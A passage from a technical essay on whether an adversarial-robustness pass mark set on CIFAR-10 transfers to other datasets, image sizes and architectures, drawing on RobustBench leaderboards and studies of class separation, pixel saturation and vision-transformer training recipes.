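This matters for any limit on an ℓ2 gradient norm. The ℓ1 norm is at most √d times the ℓ2 norm, so, to a first approximation, the loss can rise by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ times the ℓ2 norm. For a network at Auto-ART's limit of 0.1, the loss could rise by up to 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on ImageNet. Keeping the maximum at 0.17 on ImageNet would require a limit of about 0.029.

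That calculation compares two networks with the same ℓ2 gradient norm. Networks for larger pictures may have a different norm, depending on how the gradient for each input value changes as the number of values grows.

If every pixel were an independent input whose gradient stayed the same as $d$ grew, the ℓ1 norm would grow in proportion to $d$, as Goodfellow and colleagues predicted from a simple linear model. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that this ignores how people initialize networks. A neuron with $d$ inputs starts with random weights whose variance is proportional to 1/d, because otherwise the signal would grow from layer to layer. A typical weight then has size proportional to 1/√d, so the absolute values of $d$ weights add up to a total proportional to √d, while the ℓ2 norm doesn't change.

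A network could do even better by averaging blocks of neighbouring pixels, which shrinks the large picture back to a small one. The gradient with respect to each input value would then fall in proportion to 1/d. The three cases work out as follows when moving from CIFAR-10 to a 224-pixel ImageNet picture.

| What happens to each value's gradient | ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm | Loss rise at 4/255, relative to CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
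|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | × 49 | × 7 | × 24.5 |
| Falls as 1/√d (standard starting weights) | × 7 | unchanged | × 3.5 |
| Falls as 1/d (averaging) | unchanged | ÷ 7 | × 0.5 |

To stay at the same place among typical networks, a limit of 0.1 would have to rise to 0.7 in the first case, stay at 0.1 in the second and drop to 0.014 in the third.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √d result for networks at the start of training, then checked it on trained ones. They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying adjacent pixels, and trained networks of similar structure and equal parameter count at each size. After ordinary training, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d. Adversarial training slowed the growth, and enough of it stopped the growth, as if the network had first shrunk the pictures back to 32 pixels per side. Accuracy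 on unmodified pictures began to fall at about that point.

Copying pixels adds no new information, so another experiment used about 80,000 real photographs from ImageNet, grouped into 12 merged classes. Vulnerability depended on image size in much the same way as with copied pixels. Unlike with copied pixels, though, adversarially trained networks achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability on the full-size images than on shrunken ones, so the extra detail was useful.

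The models on a robustness leaderboard have mostly had adversarial training, so they probably belong somewhere between the second and third rows. Their exact position depends on how strong the training was, so one correction factor can't be right for all of them. The size experiments also used a budget of only 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fortieth of the usual 8/255. The theorem covers plain feedforward networks but not residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, and several of Talluri's ten models are residual.

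### More classes

An attack can't change the output of a classifier that gives the same answer to every picture. If all classes are equally common in the test set, this classifier's robust accuracy is 50% with two classes, 10% with ten and 1% with a hundred, at any perturbation size. It would therefore pass a 40% threshold on the two-class problem.

Differences in chance accuracy are easy to correct for. On CIFAR-10, 40% is a third of the way from chance (10%) to perfect accuracy. The equivalent is 34% with 100 classes and 33.4% with 1,000. This correction is small compared with the drop from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 in Croce and colleagues' lists. It would lower the robust accuracy of the recipe that reaches 70.69% on CIFAR-10 to about 67.8% on CIFAR-100, but the listed figure is 42.66%.

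With more classes, an attacker also has more wrong answers to aim for. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, derive an upper limit on robustness that falls as the number of classes grows. Their general formula limits the average distance an input must move to get a different answer. If classes are equally common and everything else stays the same, that limit is 28% lower for a hundred classes than for ten, and 41% lower for a thousand than for ten. They report that real networks are far below the limit, so these percentages don't convert into points of robust accuracy.

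### Distance between classes

If two pictures from different classes are nearly identical, no classifier can be robust on both, so a pass mark should perhaps be lower on datasets whose classes lie close together. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured this closeness as the ℓ∞ distance from each training picture to the nearest picture with a different label. The datasets included SVHN (photographed house numbers), MNIST (handwritten digits) and Restricted ImageNet (pictures from a subset of the ImageNet classes).

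| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance, in budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 |

(The SVHN figure leaves out three duplicate or very noisy pictures among 73,257.)

Half the distance is the relevant figure because an attacker could move both pictures until they meet in the middle. Yang and colleagues prove that whenever classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every picture correctly, even after any change of size up to r. The classifier measures the distance from a picture to each class and picks the nearest. An unaltered picture is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After a change of size r, it is at most r from its own class and at least r from the others, so its own class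 is still the nearest, or at worst tied if the change is exactly r.

By this measure, 100% robust accuracy is possible on all four datasets at their usual perturbation sizes, and on CIFAR-10 at sizes up to about 27/255. A pass mark of 40% and the leaderboard's best result of about 71% are therefore both well below any limit set by overlap between classes.

This argument has two gaps. First, the measurements cover only the pictures in the datasets, and some other possible picture of a frog may be much closer to one of a ship. Second, the ideal classifier needs to know where each class lies, which a real network has to learn from examples. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes how this learning can fail even when the classes are well separated, because a picture may be far from every other class but even farther from the known examples of its own.

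Identical images with different labels lower the best possible accuracy by at most a few hundredths of a percentage point. *OCCAM* (2024) counts none in CIFAR-10, three among 20,000 images in CIFAR-100, and eight among 40,000 images from ImageNet.

ℓ∞ distance is also not much use for predicting which dataset will be harder. It depends only on the single value that differs most, and *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) reports that it is very close to 1, the maximum, for most pairs of pictures. That paper uses ℓ2 distance instead and finds that it rises and falls with robust accuracy across altered versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found that class distance is a poor guide for choosing a budget. On a two-dimensional toy problem, the best training budget was about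 twice the value based on class separation, while on CIFAR-10 it was less than a fifth of the corresponding value.

### The lowest error any classifier could have

Several methods use conflicting pictures to derive a lower bound on error. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives one for two classes.

1. Take the same number of pictures from each class and compute all distances between the classes.
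2. Mark a pair as conflicting if its distance is at most twice the budget, since the attacker can then turn both pictures into the same one.
3. Match up as many conflicting pairs as possible, using each picture at most once.
4. Count one unavoidable error per matched pair.

For instance, with 2,000 pictures per class and 400 matched pairs, every classifier, whatever its design, would make at least 400 errors on the 4,000 pictures, or 10%. At least one classifier would make exactly 400.

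Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to two classes from each of three datasets. In ℓ∞ the bound was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, which is enough to turn any two pictures into the same uniform grey. Yang and colleagues' distances imply the same for all ten CIFAR-10 classes at 8/255. A conflict at that budget requires a distance of 0.063 or less, and the closest training pair is 0.212 apart, so the bound on the training set is exactly zero.

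With ℓ2 perturbations, the bound reached the level of guessing at a much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), so CIFAR-10's classes are further apart. Yet adversarial training stopped working on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 1.5, compared with 3.8 on MNIST and 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST. A pass mark based only on class distance would therefore be strictest on CIFAR-10, where training is hardest.

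With more than two classes, the lowest possible error also depends on whether one altered picture can pass for three or more originals. Suppose three equally likely pictures come from three classes, and each pair conflicts but no single altered picture can pass for all three. A classifier that splits its answer evenly between the two candidates in each conflict is right half the time. If one altered picture can pass for all three, the classifier can be right at most a third of the time. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) show how to compute the lowest possible error by listing every group of pictures that conflict in this way and applying linear programming, a standard method for optimising a sum under linear constraints. There are usually too many groups to list, so in practice they include only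 small ones, which still gives a valid lower bound. They found a much larger gap between adversarially trained networks and the best possible classifier than earlier work did with two classes.

Their method, like the two-class one, treats a fixed collection of pictures as if it contained every possible picture, so the bound is exact for that collection but does not cover new pictures. Both methods also count errors, as a pass mark does. A warning limit based on cross-entropy would need a bound on that loss, and *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) notes that little work has been done on computing sharp ones.

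Fawzi and colleagues avoid the fixed collection by assuming that pictures come from a smooth generator, a function that turns a list of random numbers into a picture and never changes the picture much when the numbers change a little. If the random numbers are Gaussian, over 80% of points lie within a distance of 2 from a class boundary, however the space is divided into classes, as long as no class takes up more than half of it. With 100 random numbers, a typical point is about 10 from the centre, so 2 is fairly close. Because the generator is smooth, moving a point that far changes the picture fairly little too.

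Using a generator trained on CIFAR-10, they calculate that for a quarter of pictures, a change with a tenth of the ℓ2 length of a typical picture is enough to alter any classifier's answer. If a picture's pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5, its ℓ2 length is about 28, so the change has a length of 2.8. This is larger than the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and the maximum ℓ2 length of 1.74 under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so this bound doesn't limit robust accuracy at the standard budgets either. The adversarially trained network they tested failed on a quarter of pictures with changes a fiftieth the size of the bound.

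For SVHN, the same calculation gives 0.36 of a picture's length, which leaves more room for robustness than CIFAR-10's 0.10. In Yang and colleagues' table, however, CIFAR-10 has more room than SVHN. Both results can be right because the methods use different norms and assumptions, but a tester who scaled a pass mark by this room would get opposite answers from the two methods.

### Where rescaling stops working

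If the data allow almost perfect robustness at 8/255, training must account for most of the 29 points missing on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues found large gaps between training and test accuracy for the most robust methods they tried, and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) narrowed them. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a similar gap in gradients. As training went on, gradient norms fell on the training pictures and rose on the test pictures, and the gap was wider for larger pictures. Whether a model meets a limit on the gradient therefore depends partly on which pictures the tester uses and when training stopped.

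These differences depend on how many examples the dataset has, how varied they are and how well a particular training recipe uses them. They can't be worked out from the perturbation budget, the number of pixels or the number of classes. A threshold taken from a CIFAR-10 leaderboard mostly reflects how well people have learned to train on CIFAR-10.

A single formula cannot always adapt a threshold to another dataset. Converting units, dividing by ε or correcting for chance applies the same rule to every model's score, so the ranking stays the same. If one training recipe passed the threshold on CIFAR-10 and another failed, but their order reverses on the new dataset, no such rule can reproduce both results.

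## Does a pass mark set on CIFAR-10 hold on other datasets?

The public leaderboards contain enough results to try the 40% pass mark on three datasets. The CIFAR lists here are those on RobustBench's website in April 2026. The ImageNet list, from the code repository of Croce and colleagues, dates from October 2024. These are the top entries for ℓ∞ attacks:

| Dataset | Budget | Leading model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
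|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 94-layer network, 300 million synthetic training images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 70-layer network, 50 million synthetic training images | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L, a vision transformer (a network that handles a picture as a set of patches) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

A mark of 40% is 54% of the leader's score on CIFAR-10, 67% on ImageNet and 94% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100 it therefore demands something close to the best result anyone has published. Other marks run into the same problem at different points:

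| Pass mark | CIFAR-10 entries that pass | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 92 of 99 | 27 of 38 | 26 of 30 |
| 40% | 86 of 99 | 3 of 38 | 22 of 30 |
| 50% | 74 of 99 | none | 15 of 30 |
| 60% | 33 of 99 | none | none |

However, these counts reflect differences between the listed models as well as between the datasets. The CIFAR-10 list includes several old defences whose robust accuracy later attacks reduced to almost zero, and the CIFAR-100 list has none. A fairer test compares models trained with the same recipe on each dataset.

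### The same recipes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Of the 38 entries on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, 25 have a clear counterpart on the CIFAR-10 list, from the same paper and with the same listed architecture and amount of synthetic training data. This excludes some close matches, such as two recipes that use 20 million synthetic images on CIFAR-10 and 50 million on CIFAR-100. The matched entries may still differ in training settings that RobustBench doesn't list.

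All 25 recipes pass a 40% robust accuracy mark on CIFAR-10, where the weakest scores 50.72%. Only two pass on CIFAR-100 under the same attack and budget. Robust accuracy falls by an average of 26.9 points from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, with drops ranging from 22.5 to 30.3 points.

Part of this loss comes from mistakes the network makes even without an attack. Wang2023, the 70-layer network that leads on CIFAR-100, classifies 93.25% of unmodified pictures correctly on CIFAR-10 and 75.22% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, 75.8% of its correct answers stay correct under attack. If the same share did so on CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy there would be 57.0%, about 14 points below its CIFAR-10 figure. The measured value is 42.66%, another 14 points lower, so about half of the loss comes from ordinary mistakes and half from correct answers that are easier to overturn. Correcting the pass mark for clean accuracy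 alone would still leave it much too high.

The ranking of the recipes is more consistent across the two datasets than their scores are. Of the 300 possible pairs of recipes, 256 are in the same order on both datasets, 43 are in the opposite order, and one is tied on CIFAR-10, which gives a Kendall τ of 0.71.

This agreement persists even among the best recipes, so it doesn't come mainly from the contrast between good and bad ones.

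| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Recipes | Spread on CIFAR-10 | Spread on CIFAR-100 | τ within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 60% | 8 | 60.73–70.69% | 31.08–42.66% | 0.93 |
| 55–60% | 13 | 56.14–58.04% | 28.50–35.08% | 0.22 |
| Below 55% | 4 | 50.72–54.92% | 24.57–28.42% | 1.00 |

The CIFAR-10 ranking doesn't hold in the middle, where 13 recipes lie within two points of each other. Sampling error alone could reorder some of them, but it can't explain all of the reordering, because the same 13 are spread over more than six points on CIFAR-100. Three of the 13 are vision transformers from a single paper, and they do much better on CIFAR-100 than their CIFAR-10 scores would suggest. These three account for 24 of the 43 reversed pairs. Without them, τ over the remaining 22 recipes is 0.83.

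The 0.93 at the top also deserves some caution. It is based on eight recipes, and the best three all use 50 million synthetic images, so they are not really independent. Four of the eight also come from two methods, each used at two network sizes.

### Is there a matching mark on CIFAR-100?

A stricter mark of 60% on CIFAR-10 passes the top eight of the 25 recipes. Any mark on CIFAR-100 changes the verdict on at least four recipes, or 16%. A mark of 33% changes exactly four, because it passes two vision transformers that failed on CIFAR-10 and fails two 28-layer convolutional networks that passed. Without the transformers, a mark of 32% matches the CIFAR-10 verdict on 21 of the remaining 22 recipes.

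So at this pass mark, a τ of 0.71 corresponds to an error rate of at least 16%. The rate could be quite different at another mark, because only recipes that pass on one dataset and fail on the other count as errors.

The 40% mark shows the opposite difficulty. All 25 recipes pass it on CIFAR-10, so every CIFAR-100 mark from 0 to 24.57% reproduces the verdicts perfectly, and the data can't tell these marks apart. One could fit a straight line to the 25 points:

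$$\text{CIFAR-100 robust accuracy} \approx 0.76 \times \text{CIFAR-10 robust accuracy} - 12.5,$$

with both accuracies in percent. The line explains about 85% of the variance, and a typical recipe is 1.7 points off it. It puts the equivalent of 40% at about 18%, but that means extending the line more than ten points below the weakest recipe. The correction for chance accuracy, by contrast, gives an equivalent of 34%, and 18 of the 25 recipes fall short of that on CIFAR-100. A tester who adjusted the mark only for chance would therefore still reject most of the recipes that pass on CIFAR-10.

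### When every dataset gives the same wrong order

High agreement between datasets doesn't prove that the order is right. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operator to networks that have already had adversarial training, to make their internal features sparser around their mean. It reports record AutoAttack results on all three datasets. RobustBench's lists now give lower figures:

| Dataset | Earlier record | MeanSparse under AutoAttack | MeanSparse, lowest known figure |
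|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

The lower figures on the two CIFAR lists come from AutoAttack's gradient-based search with one change. When computing gradients, the attacker replaces the part of the network that obstructs them with a smoother function.

MeanSparse beats the earlier record in all three comparisons under AutoAttack alone, but loses all three under the strongest known attacks. The ranking is consistent across datasets in both cases, even though the order is reversed. A trick that hinders an attack on one dataset will often hinder it on the next, so rankings under a single attack can agree across datasets because they share the same error.

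### ImageNet and its smaller budget

Only four recipes appear on both the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lists with the same listed architecture. Three are the vision transformers from above, which are three sizes of a design called XCiT. The fourth is a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network.

| Network | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-L12 | 57.58% | 35.08% | 47.60% |
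| XCiT-M12 | 57.27% | 34.21% | 45.24% |
| XCiT-S12 | 56.14% | 32.19% | 41.78% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.25% | not listed | 29.22% |

The four models rank in the same order in every column, but four are too few to conclude much. With a pass mark of 40%, the transformers pass on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but fail on CIFAR-100, while the ResNet-50 passes only on CIFAR-10.

The gaps between models also change from one dataset to another. The largest and smallest XCiT models are 1.4 points apart on CIFAR-10, 2.9 on CIFAR-100 and 5.8 on ImageNet. A tester who looked only at CIFAR-10 might well conclude that it hardly matters which of the two they choose.

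A much larger share of models pass the 40% mark on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, but the ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet is half the one used on CIFAR. The smaller budget partly explains why the pass rates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are similar (87% and 73%), so the similarity is not evidence that 40% is a natural boundary on both datasets.

### Changing the pixel values and nothing else

CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet differ in so many ways that comparing their leaderboards can't isolate the cause of a difference in robustness. Ding, Lui and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*. They altered the pixel values of MNIST and CIFAR-10 while keeping the pictures recognisable and the labels valid, then trained and tested new networks on each altered version.

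They started with a theoretical example in which each picture has 3,072 values, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. A picture is labelled "1" if its first value is above 0.5, so a perfect classifier needs only that value. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, can change the classifier's answer only if the first value is within 0.031 of 0.5, which is true of about 6% of pictures.

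A reversible rule can now rearrange the pictures so that the label "1" belongs to those whose values add up to more than 1,536, half the maximum. A classifier can still reach 100% clean accuracy. But the sum of 3,072 random values is typically within about 16 of 1,536, and an attacker who changes every value by 0.031 can shift the sum by up to 96. Almost every picture is now vulnerable, and a general formula that Ding and colleagues prove guarantees that at least 92% are. Clean accuracy depends only on whether the classes can be told apart, while robust accuracy also depends on where the pictures lie.

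For CIFAR-10, they used an alteration called saturation, which pushes each pixel value $x$ towards 0 or 1:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sgn}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}.$$

Level $p = 2$ leaves the images unchanged. Higher levels increase the contrast until, at infinity, every pixel value is 0 or 1. Lower levels move the values towards grey. The perturbation budget was 8/255 at every level.

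| Level p | A value of 0.6 becomes | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original) | 0.60 | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 94.5% | 82.9% | 51.7% |
| 4 | 0.72 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 0.83 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 0.91 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| Infinite | 1.00 | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

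Between levels 1 and 16, the clean accuracy of ordinary networks changes by about two percentage points, while robust accuracy changes by 46. With the same training recipe, robust accuracy is below a 40% pass mark at level 1, just above it on the original images and well above it at level 4. At level 16, plain adversarial training gives higher robust accuracy than the current CIFAR-10 leader achieves on the original images.

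Ding and colleagues measured robust accuracy with ten steps of PGD, which is weaker than AutoAttack, so the true figures are probably somewhat lower. A stronger attack is unlikely to erase the 46-point difference, though. They also used a certified method, which doesn't depend on an attack. With it, they proved that a network's error under attack was at most 3.00% on a version of MNIST with every pixel rounded to black or white. On the original MNIST, the best bound they could prove was 37.70%. Certified bounds can be loose, so the second figure may exaggerate the difficulty of the original.

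The same study made the opposite change to MNIST, blurring the digits, and used a perturbation budget of 0.3. Clean accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.3% on every version, but robust accuracy fell from 98.1% on black-and-white digits to 95.1% on the originals and 83.1% at the strongest blur. All three robust accuracy results would pass a 40% mark. With a 90% mark, which would be reasonable for MNIST, the first two would pass and the last would fail.

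Gamma correction is a milder alteration than saturation at level 16, which cameras don't produce. It raises each pixel value to a power and works much like a change of exposure. Powers from 0.6 to 1.4 turn a mid-grey of 0.5 into values from 0.66 to 0.38. Over this range, the clean accuracy of normally trained models hardly changed, but both clean and robust accuracy varied considerably after adversarial training. Two collections of the same objects, photographed under different light, might therefore need different pass marks.

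### A harder dataset can be easier to defend

Clean accuracy does not always show whether the pass mark should be raised or lowered for another dataset. Ding and colleagues show this with Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, and a second version that keeps only the outlines found by an edge detector.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy |
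|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Outlines only | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

The outlines contain less information, and an ordinary network makes over 50% more errors on them, but robust accuracy is 21 points higher. A tester who lowered the pass mark because the outlines are harder to classify would move it in the wrong direction.

Ding and colleagues tested two other explanations that might have served as a basis for adjusting a pass mark. One was that saturated pixels, which are close to 0 or 1, give an attacker less room to change them within the valid range. But when they let the attack leave that range, robust accuracy stayed at 64.0% at saturation level 4 and fell only from 79.7% to 79.4% at infinite saturation.

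The other candidate explanation was the ℓ2 distance between classes, which tends to rise with robust accuracy. To test it, they reduced the contrast of the original and the black-and-white digits until the distance between classes matched that of a blurred version. At that distance, 7.12, robust accuracy was 91.3% for the blurred digits, 94.6% for the originals and 98.6% for the black-and-white ones. The error rate was therefore about six times as high for the blurred digits as for the black-and-white ones, even though the distance was the same.

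### When the better network changes

The order also clearly reverses in the saturation experiments. Ding and colleagues trained networks of three widths on each of 14 versions of CIFAR-10. The width factor multiplies the number of channels in each layer.

| Level p | Robust accuracy, width 0.25 | Width 1 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.6% | 34.4% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original) | 35.0% | 45.5% | 43.2% |
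| 3 | 40.6% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| 4 | 46.1% | 60.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 61.9% | 74.9% | 78.1% |

The network of width 1 does better than the widest one on all seven versions up to level 3, and worse on all seven from level 4 upwards. Chance variation in training could explain any single gap of two or three points, but it is unlikely to explain a pattern this regular.

Overfitting probably explains why the wide network did poorly on the original pictures. Its robust accuracy was 90.3% on its training pictures and 43.2% on new ones, compared with 50.4% and 45.5% for the width-1 network.

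On the original pictures, width 1 passes a mark of 44% and width 4 fails it. From level 4 upwards, no mark can reproduce those two results, because width 4 passes any mark that width 1 passes. Only the contrast of the pictures changed. The leaderboards' high τ therefore applies to the recipes on them, most of which their developers tuned for ordinary photographs, and it may not extend to pictures with very different pixel values.

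### Moving a trained model to new pictures

All the comparisons so far use networks retrained on the new data. Sometimes only the images change and the classes stay the same, so an operator keeps the trained model and wants to know whether its CIFAR-10 result still holds for the new images.

Croce and colleagues give a small example in the documentation of their code. They ran four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 test pictures with the heaviest setting of simulated fog, without any attack:

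| Model | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy in heavy fog |
|---|---|---|
| Carmon2019 | 59.53% | 31.1% |
| Rice2020 | 53.42% | 22.0% |
| Engstrom2019 | 49.25% | 38.8% |
| No adversarial training | 0.0% | 74.4% |

Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same pictures, because an attacker can leave a picture unchanged. All three robust models pass a 40% mark on CIFAR-10, but all three score below it in heavy fog even without an attack. With 1,000 pictures, Engstrom2019's 38.8% is within sampling error of 40%, but an attack would lower it further. The models' ranking also changes, with the model that has the lowest robust accuracy of the three scoring highest in the fog.

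Heavy fog is an unusually bad case. Adversarial training tends to help when accuracy is averaged over many kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. Three ℓ∞-trained models on the CIFAR-10 corruption list classify between 76.8% and 82.8% of corrupted pictures correctly, compared with 73.5% for the ordinary network. Robust accuracy on corrupted pictures can't exceed these figures. They are well above a 40% pass mark, but a tester can find out how far robust accuracy falls below them only by running the attack on corrupted pictures.

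## Does it hold for vision transformers and other architectures?

In the RobustBench lists used above, a wide convolutional network leads on both CIFAR datasets, and a vision transformer leads on ImageNet. This reversal seems to come mostly from the training data and training recipe rather than the type of network. If the type of network were the main cause, a threshold tuned on one type might need adjusting for the other.

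### Patches and attention

A convolutional network slides small filters across a picture. Each filter computes a number from a few neighbouring pixels, using the same weights at every position, and later layers combine these numbers over larger and larger areas. A vision transformer first cuts the picture into square patches. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, and adds information about the patch's position.

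Its layers then update the tokens by attention. For every token, the network computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. It compares the token's query with the keys of all tokens and uses the results as weights for averaging their values:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A patch in one corner can therefore affect a patch in the opposite corner in the first layer.

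Convolution builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A transformer has to learn both from examples, so it usually needs more training data.

### Transformers on CIFAR-10

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, suspected that CIFAR-10's small training set, only 50,000 images, was holding transformers back. They used patches of 2 by 2 pixels and added 50 million images generated by a diffusion model to the adversarial training. The Wang2023 convolutional networks were trained on the same collection of generated images.

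| Network | Parameters | Generated pictures | Epochs (rounds of training) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (convolutional) | 267 million | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 (transformer) | 85 million | 50 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 (transformer) | 302 million | 50 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| WideResNet-94-16 (convolutional) | over 302 million | 300 million | 10,000 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
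| ViT-L/2 (transformer) | 302 million | 50 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

With equal data and training time, the smaller transformer leads WideResNet-70-16 by 0.62 points, or 62 of the 10,000 test images. The sampling error on each score is about ±0.9 points. Wu and colleagues also chose one training setting, the balance between robustness and clean accuracy, by comparing test scores. With the value that works best for the convolutional network, the transformer scores 70.98%, and its lead shrinks to 0.29 points. On CIFAR-100 the two are practically tied, at 42.74% and 42.67%. The larger transformer's 1.5-point lead over a convolutional network of similar size is small but may be real.

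The generated images matter far more. In a shorter run of 1,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 reached 56.9% robust accuracy against 40-step PGD (not AutoAttack) when it trained only on real CIFAR-10 images, and 73.5% when 80% of its training images were generated. With a threshold of 60%, the first version would fail and the second would pass, although the architecture is identical.

More and better generated images help convolutional networks too. Earlier versions of WideResNet-70-16 trained with one million generated images scored about 64%, although other settings also differed. Wu and colleagues didn't train WideResNet-70-16 without generated images under their own settings, so their results don't show how much more a transformer depends on these images than a convolutional network does.

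The optimiser, the rule that updates the network's weights during training, also has to suit the architecture. ViT-B/2 reached 94.35% clean accuracy with the Lion optimiser, but only 75.06% with SGD, the usual choice for convolutional networks. For a smaller WideResNet, switching between the two changed robust accuracy by 0.11 points. Training a transformer with the standard CIFAR-10 recipe would therefore wrongly suggest that transformers don't work on that dataset.

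So training data and recipe explain most of the transformers' earlier deficit on CIFAR-10. RobustBench's April 2026 list has no entry as high as the 74.97% in the last row, so that figure relies on Wu and colleagues' own evaluation.

### How much the recipe can change

In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) changed the training recipe on ImageNet while keeping the data fixed. Transformers normally train on heavily augmented pictures, made by blending two pictures together, pasting part of one into another, distorting colours or blanking out regions. They removed these augmentations and kept only cropping, flipping and mild colour changes. They also increased weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero, by a factor of ten, and raised the attack budget gradually over the first ten epochs.

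These are the robust accuracies at ℓ∞ 4/255. DeiT-S and XCiT-S12 are transformers, PoolFormer-M12 has a similar architecture, and ConvNeXt-T is a modern convolutional network.

| Network | Usual recipe | Light recipe |
|---|---|---|
| PoolFormer-M12 | 34.08% | 34.72% |
| DeiT-S | 32.70% | 37.90% |
| XCiT-S12 | 28.70% | 41.78% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.08% (training collapsed) | 44.44% |

(PoolFormer kept the usual weight decay, because its training collapsed with the higher value.)

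The networks rank in opposite order in the two columns (Kendall's τ = −1). No network passes a 40% mark with the usual recipe, but one transformer and one convolutional network do with the light recipe. Four networks are a small sample, and one of them failed to train at all, but the result shows that a ranking of architectures means little without the recipes used to train them.

For XCiT-S12, removing the heavy augmentation contributed 9.4 of the 13.1 points gained. Its clean accuracy was about 72% with both recipes, which didn't show that one was much worse. In ordinary training, the usual recipe gave all four networks higher clean accuracy, so those results would also have been misleading.

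Debenedetti and colleagues think that adversarial training already makes images so hard to learn from that heavy augmentation is too much for the network. But this can't be true in general, because Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that heavy augmentation can help when adversarial training starts from a network that already classifies ordinary images well.

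### Changing the first layers

Singh and colleagues also changed how the networks take in a picture. A standard vision transformer turns each 16-by-16-pixel patch into a token in a single step. They replaced this step with a convolutional stem, made of four small convolutional layers that each halve the picture's width and height. A 224-pixel side shrinks to 112, 56, 28 and then 14, which gives the same 196 tokens. For ConvNeXt, which starts with 4-by-4-pixel patches, they designed a stem with two such layers.

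Each row of the next table adds one change to the recipe above it. The entries are robust accuracies on ImageNet at 4/255.

| Recipe | ViT-S | ViT-S with stem | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T with stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 31.8% | 34.4% | 37.1% | 37.6% |
| Start from a trained network | 39.1% | 44.3% | 41.6% | 42.2% |
| Heavy augmentation | 39.2% | 44.0% | 46.5% | 47.5% |
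| 300 epochs | 44.0% | 48.1% | 48.6% | 49.5% |

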